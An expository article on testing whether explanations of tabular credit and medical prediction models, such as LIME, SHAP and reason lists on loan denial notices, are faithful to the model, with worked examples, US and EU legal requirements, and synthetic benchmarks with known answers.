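# Evaluating the correctness of explanations for tabular prediction models in high-stakes decisions

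## Tabular models, their explanations and two meanings of correctness

A tabular model makes a prediction from a row of named columns, called features, such as a person's income, age or latest blood test result. Banks use tabular models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals to estimate whether a patient will get worse, and payment companies to pick out transactions that look like fraud. The strongest models are too large for anyone to read, so the people who run them usually add an explainer, a procedure that explains a given prediction, most often by naming the features that mattered. Evaluating an explanation means finding out whether it is correct, but people often confuse two meanings of "correct". An explanation can be right about the model, or right about the world, meaning credit, pneumonia or fraud itself.

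Mistakes of either kind do damage. A declined applicant who is told they had too many credit inquiries may stop applying for cards for a year, when the model had penalized their short credit history. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a clinician who consults an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and ends up relying on the model for the wrong reasons. A developer with a wrong explanation tries to fix the wrong feature. The paper also describes a worse case in lending, where US law requires creditors to state their principal reasons for a denial. A creditor could report an innocuous reason when the decision was really based on a protected characteristic. An auditor who saw only the stated reasons would not detect this.

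### From a row to a decision

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo worked through a credit card application using simulated records of 50,000 customers. Ten features describe each customer's balances, length of credit history, utilization (how much of the available credit the customer has drawn), late payments and recent credit inquiries. The model uses these features to estimate the probability that the customer will default within 18 months. The lender declines anyone whose estimate is above a chosen threshold, 0.25 in this example, so it declines an applicant whose estimate is 0.294.

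Credit models usually work in log-odds, which lets them add contributions without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. If $p$ is the probability of default, the odds are $p/(1-p)$ and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of one half gives log-odds of 0, and lower probabilities give negative numbers. The applicant's log-odds are −0.876, and the threshold is about −1.10. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of a rise from 10 to 20 percent, which multiplies the odds by 2.25 and so adds 0.81 to the log-odds. Starting from 50 percent, adding 0.81 to the log-odds raises the probability to about 69 percent.

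The scorecard is the oldest kind of model still in wide use. It sorts each feature into categories, gives every category a number of points and adds the points up. Scorecards built on logistic regression became the industry default by the 1990s, and according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) nothing has displaced them in regulated retail lending. Their simplicity is also a limitation, because the points for one feature do not depend on the others. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a utilization of 85 percent gets the same value in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with several recent ones.

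Boosted trees remove that restriction. A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no tests ("is utilization above 60 percent?"), and each branch ends in a number. Gradient boosting grows hundreds of small trees in sequence, fitting each to the remaining errors of the earlier trees, and adds their numbers into one score. Since a tree can test utilization on one branch but not on another, the effect of utilization can depend on the rest of the record. This improves predictions, but it leaves the lender with no table of points to show a regulator.

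Boosted trees led on tabular data for two decades, but the strongest tabular foundation models now rank well ahead of tuned boosted trees on two broad benchmarks, according to *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026). Developers pretrain these models on many tables, often synthetic, so that they can predict on a new table without ordinary training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 credit-default datasets, and two recent foundation models had the best average results. The largest model in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* has 214 million parameters, so reading the model directly is even less practical than it was with trees.

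### Kinds of explanation

An attribution is a list of signed numbers, one per feature, giving each feature's contribution to one prediction. The explainer measures these contributions against a reference profile, a row of feature values with which it compares the case. Nair and colleagues used a profile with a default probability of 0.016, or −4.117 in log-odds, so the gap to their declined applicant is 3.241. Their attribution gives 1.928 of this gap to a short credit history, 1.010 to credit inquiries in the past year, 0.186 to card inquiries over two years and 0.112 to average card balance. The other six features add almost nothing. None of these numbers is a causal effect, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call mistaking them for one a major source of misreading in high-stakes fields. The 1.928 describes the model's score and is not evidence that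 an older account would make this person more likely to repay.

A reason list gives the top entries of an attribution without their numbers, such as "short credit history, many recent inquiries." A declined applicant gets roughly this list in a letter, and cannot tell from it that credit history counted for nearly twice as much as the past year's inquiries.

A counterfactual explanation names feature changes that would have altered the prediction. For the same applicant, it looks quite different from the attribution. The applicant missed approval by only about 0.22 in log-odds, so a small change would have been enough, while the attribution divides up a gap of 3.241. Nair and colleagues consider the nearest point on the approval boundary as one possible comparison, but they see two difficulties with it. The boundary is itself estimated from data, and the comparison differs from one applicant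 to the next, which makes it hard to explain to many customers. The nearest point may also call for changes that the applicant cannot easily make, such as quickly lengthening a credit history.

An explanation can also be a rule, which gives a set of feature values that settles the outcome regardless of the other features. In *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021) define a correct explanation for categorical data as a core set of values such that every row containing them has the same positive label. If every foul-smelling mushroom in a dataset is poisonous, then "foul smell" is a correct explanation for any one of them, whatever the color of its cap.

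Some models need no separate explainer because people can read them directly. Scorecards belong here, and so do additive models, which draw one curve per feature and add up the heights:

$$f(x) = g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_K(x_K)$$

The contribution of feature $k$, relative to a reference profile $r$, is $g_k(x_k) - g_k(r_k)$. If the model also contains a term such as $b\,x_1x_2$, the effect of that term belongs to both features, and someone has to decide how to split it between them.

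Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against assuming that a model is readable without checking. Their example is the attention mechanism in language models (the weights a network places on different words), which researchers treated as readable until later work cast doubt on this. The warning matters less for a scorecard of a dozen lines, whose arithmetic anyone can redo by hand, but it still applies to a linear model with hundreds of features, which is open to inspection but too large for a person to take in.

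### LIME: a linear model fitted around one case

All other models can be explained with methods that need only the model's outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of the best known, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It is based on the idea that a complicated model may be close to linear near a single case. The procedure has four steps.

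1. Make several thousand artificial neighbors by altering features of the row.
2. Run the model on each neighbor and record its output.
3. Weight each neighbor by its closeness to the original row, using $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance and $\sigma$ sets how wide the neighborhood is.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the attribution.

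The standard version of LIME for tables cuts each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. For each feature, the linear model gets only a 1 or a 0, depending on whether the neighbor falls into the same bin as the original row. A coefficient for income therefore compares the applicant's income bin with the other three, and does not show the effect of earning a thousand more. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that LIME draws the bins uniformly and independently for each feature. Independent draws can produce rows that no applicant could have, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of credit history. They also scatter the neighbors widely. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes the result as closer to a global sample than a local one, so the distance weights have to restore locality.

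Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged the main limitation, which is that no linear explanation will be faithful to a model that is highly nonlinear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the neighbors and showing the user the result.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The other main approach comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a coalition should divide what they win together. For a prediction, the features take the place of the players and the score takes the place of the winnings. Begin with the reference profile and switch its features, one at a time, to the applicant's values. Each switch moves the score by some amount. That amount can depend on which features have already switched, so do this for every possible order and average:

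$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{K!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S_R \cup \{k\}) - v(S_R)\right]$$

Here $K$ is the number of features, $R$ is one order of switching, $S_R$ is the set of features that switch before feature $k$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the score of a row that has the applicant's values for the features in $S$ and the reference values elsewhere. In any single order, the movements add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score, so the averages do too. Nair and colleagues computed their attribution this way. The calculation takes 1,024 scored rows with ten features, and each further feature doubles that number.

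*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned the idea into a general tool called SHAP, which usually starts from an average prediction over the data instead of one fixed profile. The paper proves that, among explanations that add up one contribution per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions sum to the prediction, an absent feature contributes nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same. The proof determines how to average once someone has defined what it means for a feature to be absent, but several definitions are reasonable.

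Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values if it has no penalty for complexity and gives each neighbor the weight $(K-1)/\left[\binom{K}{s}\,s\,(K-s)\right]$, where $s$ is the number of the neighbor's $K$ features that match the applicant's values. For tree models, TreeExplainer, the method from *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), computes exact Shapley values faster. Baesens and colleagues note that SHAP is now popular in the credit industry.

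### A loan with four factors

Shanklin and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. A denied applicant has a short credit history, high utilization, a delinquency (a missed payment) and several recent inquiries, while a reference profile has none of these. Short history and high utilization together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but either one alone adds nothing. The delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. The applicant's score is therefore 9.5 higher than the reference profile's.

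Four factors can switch in 24 orders. Short history switches before high utilization in 12 of them, where it adds nothing, and after it in the other 12, where it adds 4. Its average contribution is therefore 2, and the same reasoning gives 2 for high utilization.

| Factor | Rise in 12 of the orders | Rise in the other 12 | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| High utilization | 4 | 0 | 2 |
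| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The shares sum to 9.5, as they must.

LIME can give different numbers for the same applicant. Suppose the neighbors are all 16 combinations of the four factors, and a neighbor's weight is multiplied by $q$ for each factor switched back to the reference. Delinquency and inquiries keep their values of 3 and 2.5, but the linear fit gives short history and high utilization $4/(1+q)$ each. In a very wide neighborhood, $q$ is close to 1 and both get about 2, so they rank last. In a very narrow one, $q$ is close to 0 and both get nearly 4, so they rank first. Changing a setting in the explainer can therefore reverse the ranking even though the model stays the same. The numbers also don't have to add up. With $q$ at 1, the fitted line puts the applicant 8.5 above the reference instead of 9.5. Lundberg and Lee objected to LIME's hand-picked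 weights for this reason.

### Faithful, sensible or merely convincing

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the model's behavior for the case explained. Agreement with domain knowledge is how closely the explanation matches expert opinion or established findings about the outcome. An explanation can have either without the other.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. A model trained on such data can pass its accuracy checks by relying on the ID, and will fail on new patients. A faithful explanation of its predictions lists the patient ID among the main reasons. A doctor would rightly call this nonsense, but the fault is in the model, and the explanation has exposed it. The most famous case of this sort is the pneumonia model that treated asthma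 as a sign of lower risk. Anyone who grades explanations by whether they make medical sense would give the patient ID explanation a low grade, and might well prefer an explainer that hid the problem.

The opposite failure, in which an explanation credits a plausible feature that the model doesn't use, is harder to notice. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on US health survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Chen and colleagues computed Shapley values in a way that preserves correlations between features, filling in unknown features with values that tend to accompany the known ones, and body mass index received credit for the predictions. Few doctors would object, since body weight is relevant to health,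 but changing body mass index could not change this model's predictions. When they computed the values in a way that breaks the correlations, body mass index received exactly zero credit.

They call the first result "true to the data" rather than a mistake, and the zero "true to the model". Two further experiments show when each is useful. Using records from the lending site LendingClub, they ranked each applicant's features by both methods and reset the top ones, up to ten, to their average values. The ranking that was true to the model lowered the predicted log-odds of default much further. The other experiment used gene measurements from leukemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. There, the ranking that was true to the data found more of the 40. A biologist looking for genes to test can reasonably want an explanation that is true to the data. But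 a declined applicant needs to know how one particular model made its prediction, so an explanation that is false of that model is wrong for them, even if it sounds sensible.

A third property, plausibility, is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

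Even a measured benefit to users is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, although none of the highlights would show how the model made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg propose testing faithfulness separately, without human ratings, and treating it as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than its model must leave something out.

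Even researchers who set out to measure correctness have difficulty keeping its two meanings apart. Yalcin and colleagues trained a standard classifier on a well-known dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, and it separated edible from poisonous almost perfectly. For 1,527 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms, LIME and SHAP named different top features. To find out which explainer was right, they built artificial datasets with known explanations. But they define a correct explanation by the labels in the data, not by the classifier's behavior. They score only the cases that the classifier gets right, which reduces the problem, but a classifier can reach the right label by a shortcut, and an explainer that faithfully reported the shortcut would receive a lower score.

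## Deciding what an explanation claims before testing it

A tester who compares an explanation with the model instead of the labels still has to decide what the explanation claims about the model. In the loan example with four factors, the Shapley attribution gives 2 to short credit history, 2 to high utilization, 3 to the delinquency and 2.5 to the inquiries. These numbers correctly divide the 9.5 difference in log-odds between the applicant and the reference profile, but two of them are wrong as predictions of what happens when one factor changes. Setting either credit history or utilization alone back to its reference value lowers the log-odds by 4, not 2. The attribution also misranks single changes, because it puts the two factors with the largest effects last.

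A reason list is just as ambiguous. "Delinquency and inquiries" could mean that these factors were necessary, so the score would fall a long way without them, or that they are enough by themselves to produce a high score. The table applies both readings to three possible lists for the same applicant.

| Factors listed | Fall in log-odds when only these return to their reference values | Rise above the reference when only these keep the applicant's values |
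|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Short history, high utilization | 4 | 4 |
| Short history, delinquency | 7 | 3 |

The list "short history, delinquency" is the best of the three if a list should name what the score depends on, but the worst if it should name factors that are enough on their own.

### Three choices behind a test

Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness test into three choices, which together they call a faithfulness specification. The comparisons are the altered rows set beside the real case, along with the weight each one gets. The assessment rule defines what the model should do at an altered row if the explanation is right. Aggregation combines the results into one score, usually by averaging them and sometimes by computing a correlation.

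The choice of comparisons alone can change the verdict on an explanation. Suppose a tester checks the attribution above by resetting one factor at a time and squaring the gap between the predicted and actual falls in the score. The gaps are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the average squared error is 2. Another tester always resets history and utilization together, as one factor. The attribution predicts a fall of 4 for that reset and the score falls by 4, so the error is zero in every comparison.

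Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in this form without changing how each test ranks any two explanations. Some tests check whether the attribution's numbers track changes in the score. Others check whether disturbing the named features moves the score, and the rest check whether the named features can support the score while the other features change or disappear. The researchers also show that any two of three well-known tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

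Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. An explanation should describe the model accurately, but we can only judge accuracy against a definite claim. An attribution or a list of reasons doesn't include one, so the claim has to come from how the explanation will be used. They cite later work by Jacovi and Goldberg that takes a similar position, calling the requirement vague and proposing that an explanation should be faithful to the causal story people read into it.

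The 7 and the 3 in the table are both exact, so better measurement would not make them agree. This makes it hard to maintain that the tests are imperfect ways of measuring a single quantity, which is one version of the rival view that one standard is right and the others are mistakes or approximations.

One could hold that an explanation is faithful only if it describes how the model actually computes its output, in which case no test on inputs and outputs can determine whether an explanation is faithful. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight tests judge accuracy against the model's scores. But their framework admits only tests whose assessment rule uses those scores, so this agreement is partly a result of how they chose the tests. They also exclude tests that retrain the model. The model's scores are probably the right standard for a lender that declines people by comparing a score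 with a threshold, since nothing else about the model affects the applicant. The argument for using scores is weaker for a developer who wants to repair the model's internals.

Even if faithfulness is incomplete, a tester is not free to pick whichever test gives the best result. Once the claim is fixed, an explanation is either right or wrong about it. The tester must still justify the choice of claim, and in lending the law provides part of that justification.

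### What US law asks of a denial notice

Since 1976, amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act have required US creditors to explain denials. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a creditor that denies credit must give applicants an adverse action notice that either states the "principal reasons" or tells them that they can ask for those reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation, comes close to defining faithfulness. It requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored."

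If the lender used a scoring system, the notice may list only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason. The notice therefore has to be correct about the model. The lender must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness, as in the interpretation's example, "age of automobile."

The creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence." There is no fixed number of reasons, though the interpretation advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must still be specific, and America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a creditor cannot simply cite its internal standards or a failing score. If a person and a model both take part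 in the decision, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed, or from both if both contributed. A tester who examines only the model could therefore approve reasons from the wrong part of the decision.

The interpretation doesn't require a particular method for choosing reasons, but it describes two acceptable ones. A creditor can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score. Or it can use the average for all applicants. The two methods can rank factors differently. Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant 20 points for credit history and 30 for inquiries, where more points are better. Applicants near the passing score average 25 and 45, while all applicants average 50 and 50. Compared with applicants near the passing score, this applicant is 5 points short on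 history and 15 short on inquiries, so inquiries rank first. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 30 and 20, so history ranks first. A notice that lists several reasons might include both, but if the scorecard has a dozen factors, the choice of average can determine which ones appear.

Shanklin and colleagues report that the CFPB stated in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew its circulars on the subject in 2025, along with much of its other guidance, but the duty did not depend on the circulars.

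On April 22, 2026, the bureau issued a final rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Accurate notices arguably matter more as a result, because legislators wanted them partly to discourage discrimination, and a false reason can hide differential treatment, which is still unlawful.

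Bank regulators returned to the subject in November 2026, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners called *Super Intelligence* (2026), the agency's term for AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the framework covers credit decisions and leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged. It states that complexity and opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, but it sets no enforceable standards.

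The advocacy group Better Markets objected that the framework does not address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, as NJTODAY.NEWS reported in *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Neither the framework nor the 2026 rule gives testers a new criterion. They still rely mainly on the older interpretation, which lets the lender choose a procedure.

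### How the Wells Fargo procedure picks reasons

Nair and colleagues proposed one such procedure at Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The lender first combines related features into factors that it can describe to an applicant. It then picks an approved reference profile and divides the difference between the applicant's score and the profile's score among these factors. It does this with Baseline Shapley, the version of Shapley values that compares a case with a single fixed profile. The factors that contribute most to the difference become the reasons on the notice.

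Grouping features matters because credit files measure the same thing several times. A second declined applicant in the simulated data has an estimated default probability of 0.858. The four largest single-feature contributions are 1.850 for accounts 30 days late, 1.712 for the amount past due, 1.565 for credit age and 0.984 for accounts 60 days late. A notice listing these four as reasons would mention late payment three times. After grouping, late payment contributes 4.476 and credit age 1.785, and no other factor raises the score.

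The contribution of credit age changed even though Nair and colleagues did not group it with any other feature. Grouping alters the orders in which factors can switch, so it can alter every share. The three late-payment features also sum to 4.546 before grouping, slightly more than the group's 4.476. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore warn that a lender generally cannot get group contributions by adding up feature contributions from a tool such as TreeExplainer. They also point out that a group's contribution doesn't determine what the lender should put in the notice. A large contribution from revolving credit could come from high utilization, a high balance or a low limit, and the applicant would need to do something different in each case.

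The reference profile affects what the numbers mean even more. Nair and colleagues' illustration sets each feature to its 75th percentile, after reversing credit age so that higher values mean more risk. For the first declined applicant, who narrowly missed approval, about 93 percent of the gap that the attribution divides up lies between this profile and the approval line. Most of the attribution therefore explains why this applicant is riskier than a very safe customer, rather than why the lender declined them.

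Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval line. A notice explains why the lender denied an application instead of approving it, and one of the two official methods uses applicants who barely passed. A reference near the line also serves the notice's educational purpose by showing where the application fell short of qualifying. The procedure allows this choice, and Nair and colleagues say any reference will work mathematically.

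Sudjianto and Burakov describe a possible compromise between a distant profile and the nearest point on the line, in which the lender computes the contributions against several applicants who passed and takes a weighted average. If those applicants are close to the line, the result depends less on any one profile. The contributions still add up exactly to the average gap, but Sudjianto and Burakov note that this is no evidence that the lender chose suitable references.

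### When the largest shares are the wrong reasons

Factors that work together remain a problem even with a good reference. In the four-factor loan, a notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries, which have the largest shares. Yet correcting either history or utilization alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor would.

This can decide whether the applicant gets the loan. Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores less than 6 above the reference profile, and the applicant scores 9.5 above it. If the credit bureau misreported utilization, correcting the error would reduce that gap to 5.5, and the lender would approve the loan. Correcting only the delinquency would leave the gap at 6.5, and correcting only the inquiries would leave it at 7. The notice would lead the applicant to check the delinquency and the inquiries, neither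 of which could change the decision by itself, and would give no reason to check utilization, which could.

The alternative of ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can miss factors that matter, as a case from Shanklin and colleagues shows. Suppose the same penalty of 4 applies whether an applicant has a short history, high utilization, or both. For an applicant with both, correcting either one leaves the penalty in place, so the rule assigns no effect to either factor, although together they add 4 to the score.

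The Shapley attribution is 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 in both models. With the either-or penalty, whichever of the two factors switches first adds 4 and the other adds nothing, so each still averages 2. Someone who has only these numbers cannot tell whether paying down a credit card would lower the log-odds by 4 or leave them unchanged.

Shapley shares have the advantage of not counting the same joint effect in full for several factors. But this supports the Wells Fargo ranking only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the gap. Regulation B does not define the phrase that way, and a notice doesn't report shares. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. If the notice is meant to help people find errors or improve their applications, the four-factor case is a strong reason not to use the shares alone. A lender could keep the Shapley ranking and also check single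 and paired corrections, which would show the difference between the two models.

### Replacing a feature alone or along with its companions

All these calculations replace some of the applicant's values and keep the rest. As with LIME, this can produce unrealistic rows when features are correlated. Independent replacement, also called interventional, uses such rows anyway. Conditional replacement, also called observational, chooses replacement values that usually accompany the ones that were kept.

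Conditional replacement gave body mass index credit in a mortality model that did not use it. A two-feature model shows how this happens. Suppose a lender rescales utilization and total balance so that each averages zero, and the model ignores balance and outputs utilization as its score. The correlation between the two features is 0.8, so the expected utilization of someone with balance $x_2$ is $0.8x_2$. An applicant with a value of 2 on both features scores 2.

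Under conditional replacement, learning the balance first raises the expected score from 0 to 1.6, because people with high balances tend to have high utilization. Learning utilization then adds the other 0.4. In the opposite order, utilization adds 2 and balance adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives

$$\phi_{\text{balance}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.6 + 0) = 0.8, \qquad \phi_{\text{utilization}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4 + 2) = 1.2$$

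Independent replacement assigns 0 to balance and 2 to utilization. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), this method gives credit only to features the model uses.

Chen and colleagues leave the choice between the two to the application, and for US denial notices the official interpretation appears to decide it. A notice may only give factors that the system scored, so a method that can name total balance in this example is unsuitable. Baseline Shapley meets this requirement because it substitutes the reference values without regard to correlations, but the model may be unreliable on the unusual rows that result. Nair and colleagues recommend moving strongly correlated features together to avoid some of those rows.

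An auditor looking for hidden discrimination may prefer conditional replacement to independent replacement. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. If a model relies on a proxy for race but has no column for race, independent replacement will always give race zero credit. Conditional replacement can reveal the association if the auditor has data on race, but the association does not prove that the model discriminates.

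*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that conditional replacement also requires modeling how the features depend on one another, which is not trivial. An error in this step can make the attribution wrong even if the prediction model and the Shapley arithmetic are fine.

A third option is to follow cause and effect, so that changing a feature also changes whatever it causes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) works this out for linear models with two features. The causal values match those from independent replacement if a common cause produces the correlation, and those from conditional replacement if the features influence each other in a cycle. Conditional replacement gives the same values in both cases, so those values cannot show which causal structure is true. The causal version requires domain knowledge that the prediction model does not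 contain.

### What EU law asks

EU law puts more weight on how the person's own data led to the result. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice ruled on February 27, 2025, that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles the person to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every computational step does not meet this requirement.

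The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. That is a claim about the effect of changing the data, so a tester should check it by changing the data. An attribution that assigns utilization a value of 2 does not supply this information if correcting utilization would lower the score by 4, even if the attribution was calculated correctly.

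Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies when the decision relies on the output of certain high-risk systems. The organization using the system must explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. Credit scoring of individuals is on the high-risk list, but systems for detecting financial fraud are not. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the article's start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so a lender may need to check the date in the current consolidated text.

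### A specification to fill in

A tester can record these decisions on one page before running any tests. The example entries below are for a denial notice that should help applicants find the most consequential problems in their files. Under these entries, the explanation "delinquency, inquiries" fails for the original four-factor applicant, because correcting both lowers the log-odds by 5.5, while correcting the delinquency and the short history lowers them by 7. It passes under the either-or penalty, where correcting any other pair lowers the log-odds by at most 5.5.

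| Item | What to write down | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The decision and the scale of the score | Denial of a loan; log-odds of default |
| Explanation | Its form and length | Reason list with two grouped factors |
| Claim | One sentence that could turn out to be false | Correcting these two factors lowers the score at least as much as correcting any other two |
| Reference profile | The values used and why | Applicants who barely passed, with results averaged over several of them |
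| Replacement | Independent, conditional or causal, and which features move together | Independent; all late-payment features move together |
| Comparisons | The altered rows and their weights | Every pair of factors, with equal weight |
| Assessment rule | What the model should do if the claim is true | The listed pair produces a fall at least as large as the other pair's |
| Aggregation | How to combine the results | One failed comparison fails the notice; report the share of notices that pass |
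| Pass mark | The lowest acceptable result, set in advance | 95 percent of notices |
| Justification | The law or purpose behind each choice | Regulation B for using only scored factors; error correction for the claim |

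## Choosing datasets and building cases with a known answer

A written specification defines what an explanation claims. To measure how often those claims are true, a tester also needs cases where the correct explanation is known, which real loan files and patient records do not provide. Katakam (2026) notes in *AGOP-IxG* that people tend to check instead whether explainers agree with each other or whether experts find the results plausible. Katakam calls this circular, since explainers can agree without being right.

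In a known-answer test, the tester builds the data or the model so that they can work out the right explanation beforehand. They then run the explainer and compare its output with that explanation.

### Three sources of a known answer

One option is to invent a rule, generate rows, label them by the rule and train a model on the result. *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) includes a simple case with 1,000 rows, two unrelated features and a label that depends only on the first. A logistic regression trained on 70 percent of the rows had coefficients of 11.98 and 0.04, so it had learned the rule. The SHAP values for the first feature were about a hundred times as large as those for the second.

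Another option is to train a transparent model on real data and read the answer from the model. The tester can read the coefficients of a logistic regression, or follow a row down a decision tree and note which features the tree checks along the way. The tester doesn't need to know what rule produced the data, but the method only works for models simple enough to read.

The third source also works with complicated models. The tester deletes a column, retrains the model without it, and gives the explainer the full rows and a small wrapper that discards the column before scoring. The column cannot affect the score, so its correct attribution is zero. This holds only under independent replacement, since conditional replacement can assign a nonzero attribution to an unused feature. The test also checks only one attribution per case, so an explainer can pass it and still get every other feature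 wrong.

How the tester removes the feature matters. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) removes age from the Pima diabetes data by transforming the eight original features into seven new ones that are uncorrelated with age, rather than just dropping the age column, and then trains a logistic regression on them. The paper's own explainer gave age no weight, but SHAP and LIME still did, which the paper counts against them.

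They may have been right about the model. Since they reported a value for age, they presumably worked with the original eight columns. Suppose the number of pregnancies rises by 0.1 per year of age on average, and the transformation removes this trend by computing pregnancies minus 0.1 times age. The new feature is uncorrelated with age, but adding ten years to a patient's age while leaving the other columns alone lowers it by 1, which can change the model's score. Dropping the column outright avoids this problem.

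### One generator and its score, step by step

Yalcin and colleagues wanted a synthetic rule harder than "positive if feature 2 is above 50", so in their datasets the features that determine the label change from row to row. Each row is a string of symbols, and each position in the string is a feature.

1. Write a grammar, which is a set of rules for building strings out of blocks. In their small example the blocks are the pairs 00, 11, 01 and 10, and further rules limit which pairs can appear together.
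2. Generate a string and count its blocks. The string 11000000 contains 11 once and 00 three times.
3. Label the string positive if any block appears more often than a threshold, which is two in this example. The string 11000000 is positive. The string 11000110 contains each pair once, so it is negative.
4. Store the positions of the repeated block as the correct explanation. For 11000000 these are the last six positions.
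5. Train a classifier, and run the explainer on the positive strings that the classifier gets right.
6. Take the explainer's top $k$ features and compute

$$k\text{-accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of the top } k \text{ that belong to the correct explanation}}{k}$$

With $k=6$, an explainer that names position 2 and positions 4 to 8 gets five out of six right, for a score of 0.83. This is only 0.08 above the average for random guessing, which is 0.75. The lowest possible score is 0.67, because any six of the eight positions must include at least four of the correct ones. Reports of k-accuracy should therefore include the average score for random guessing.

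In larger experiments, Yalcin and colleagues generated strings of 20 to 35 symbols from random grammars and trained random forests (large collections of decision trees) on them. SHAP's k-accuracy was on average 37 percent higher than LIME's. Both explainers and the classifier did worse as the grammars got more complicated. Explanation accuracy correlated with classifier performance, at 0.62 for SHAP and 0.46 for LIME.

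That correlation is difficult to interpret. Explainers may really do worse on harder problems, but the forest is also more likely to have relied on a shortcut on those problems, which lowers the score of even a faithful explanation.

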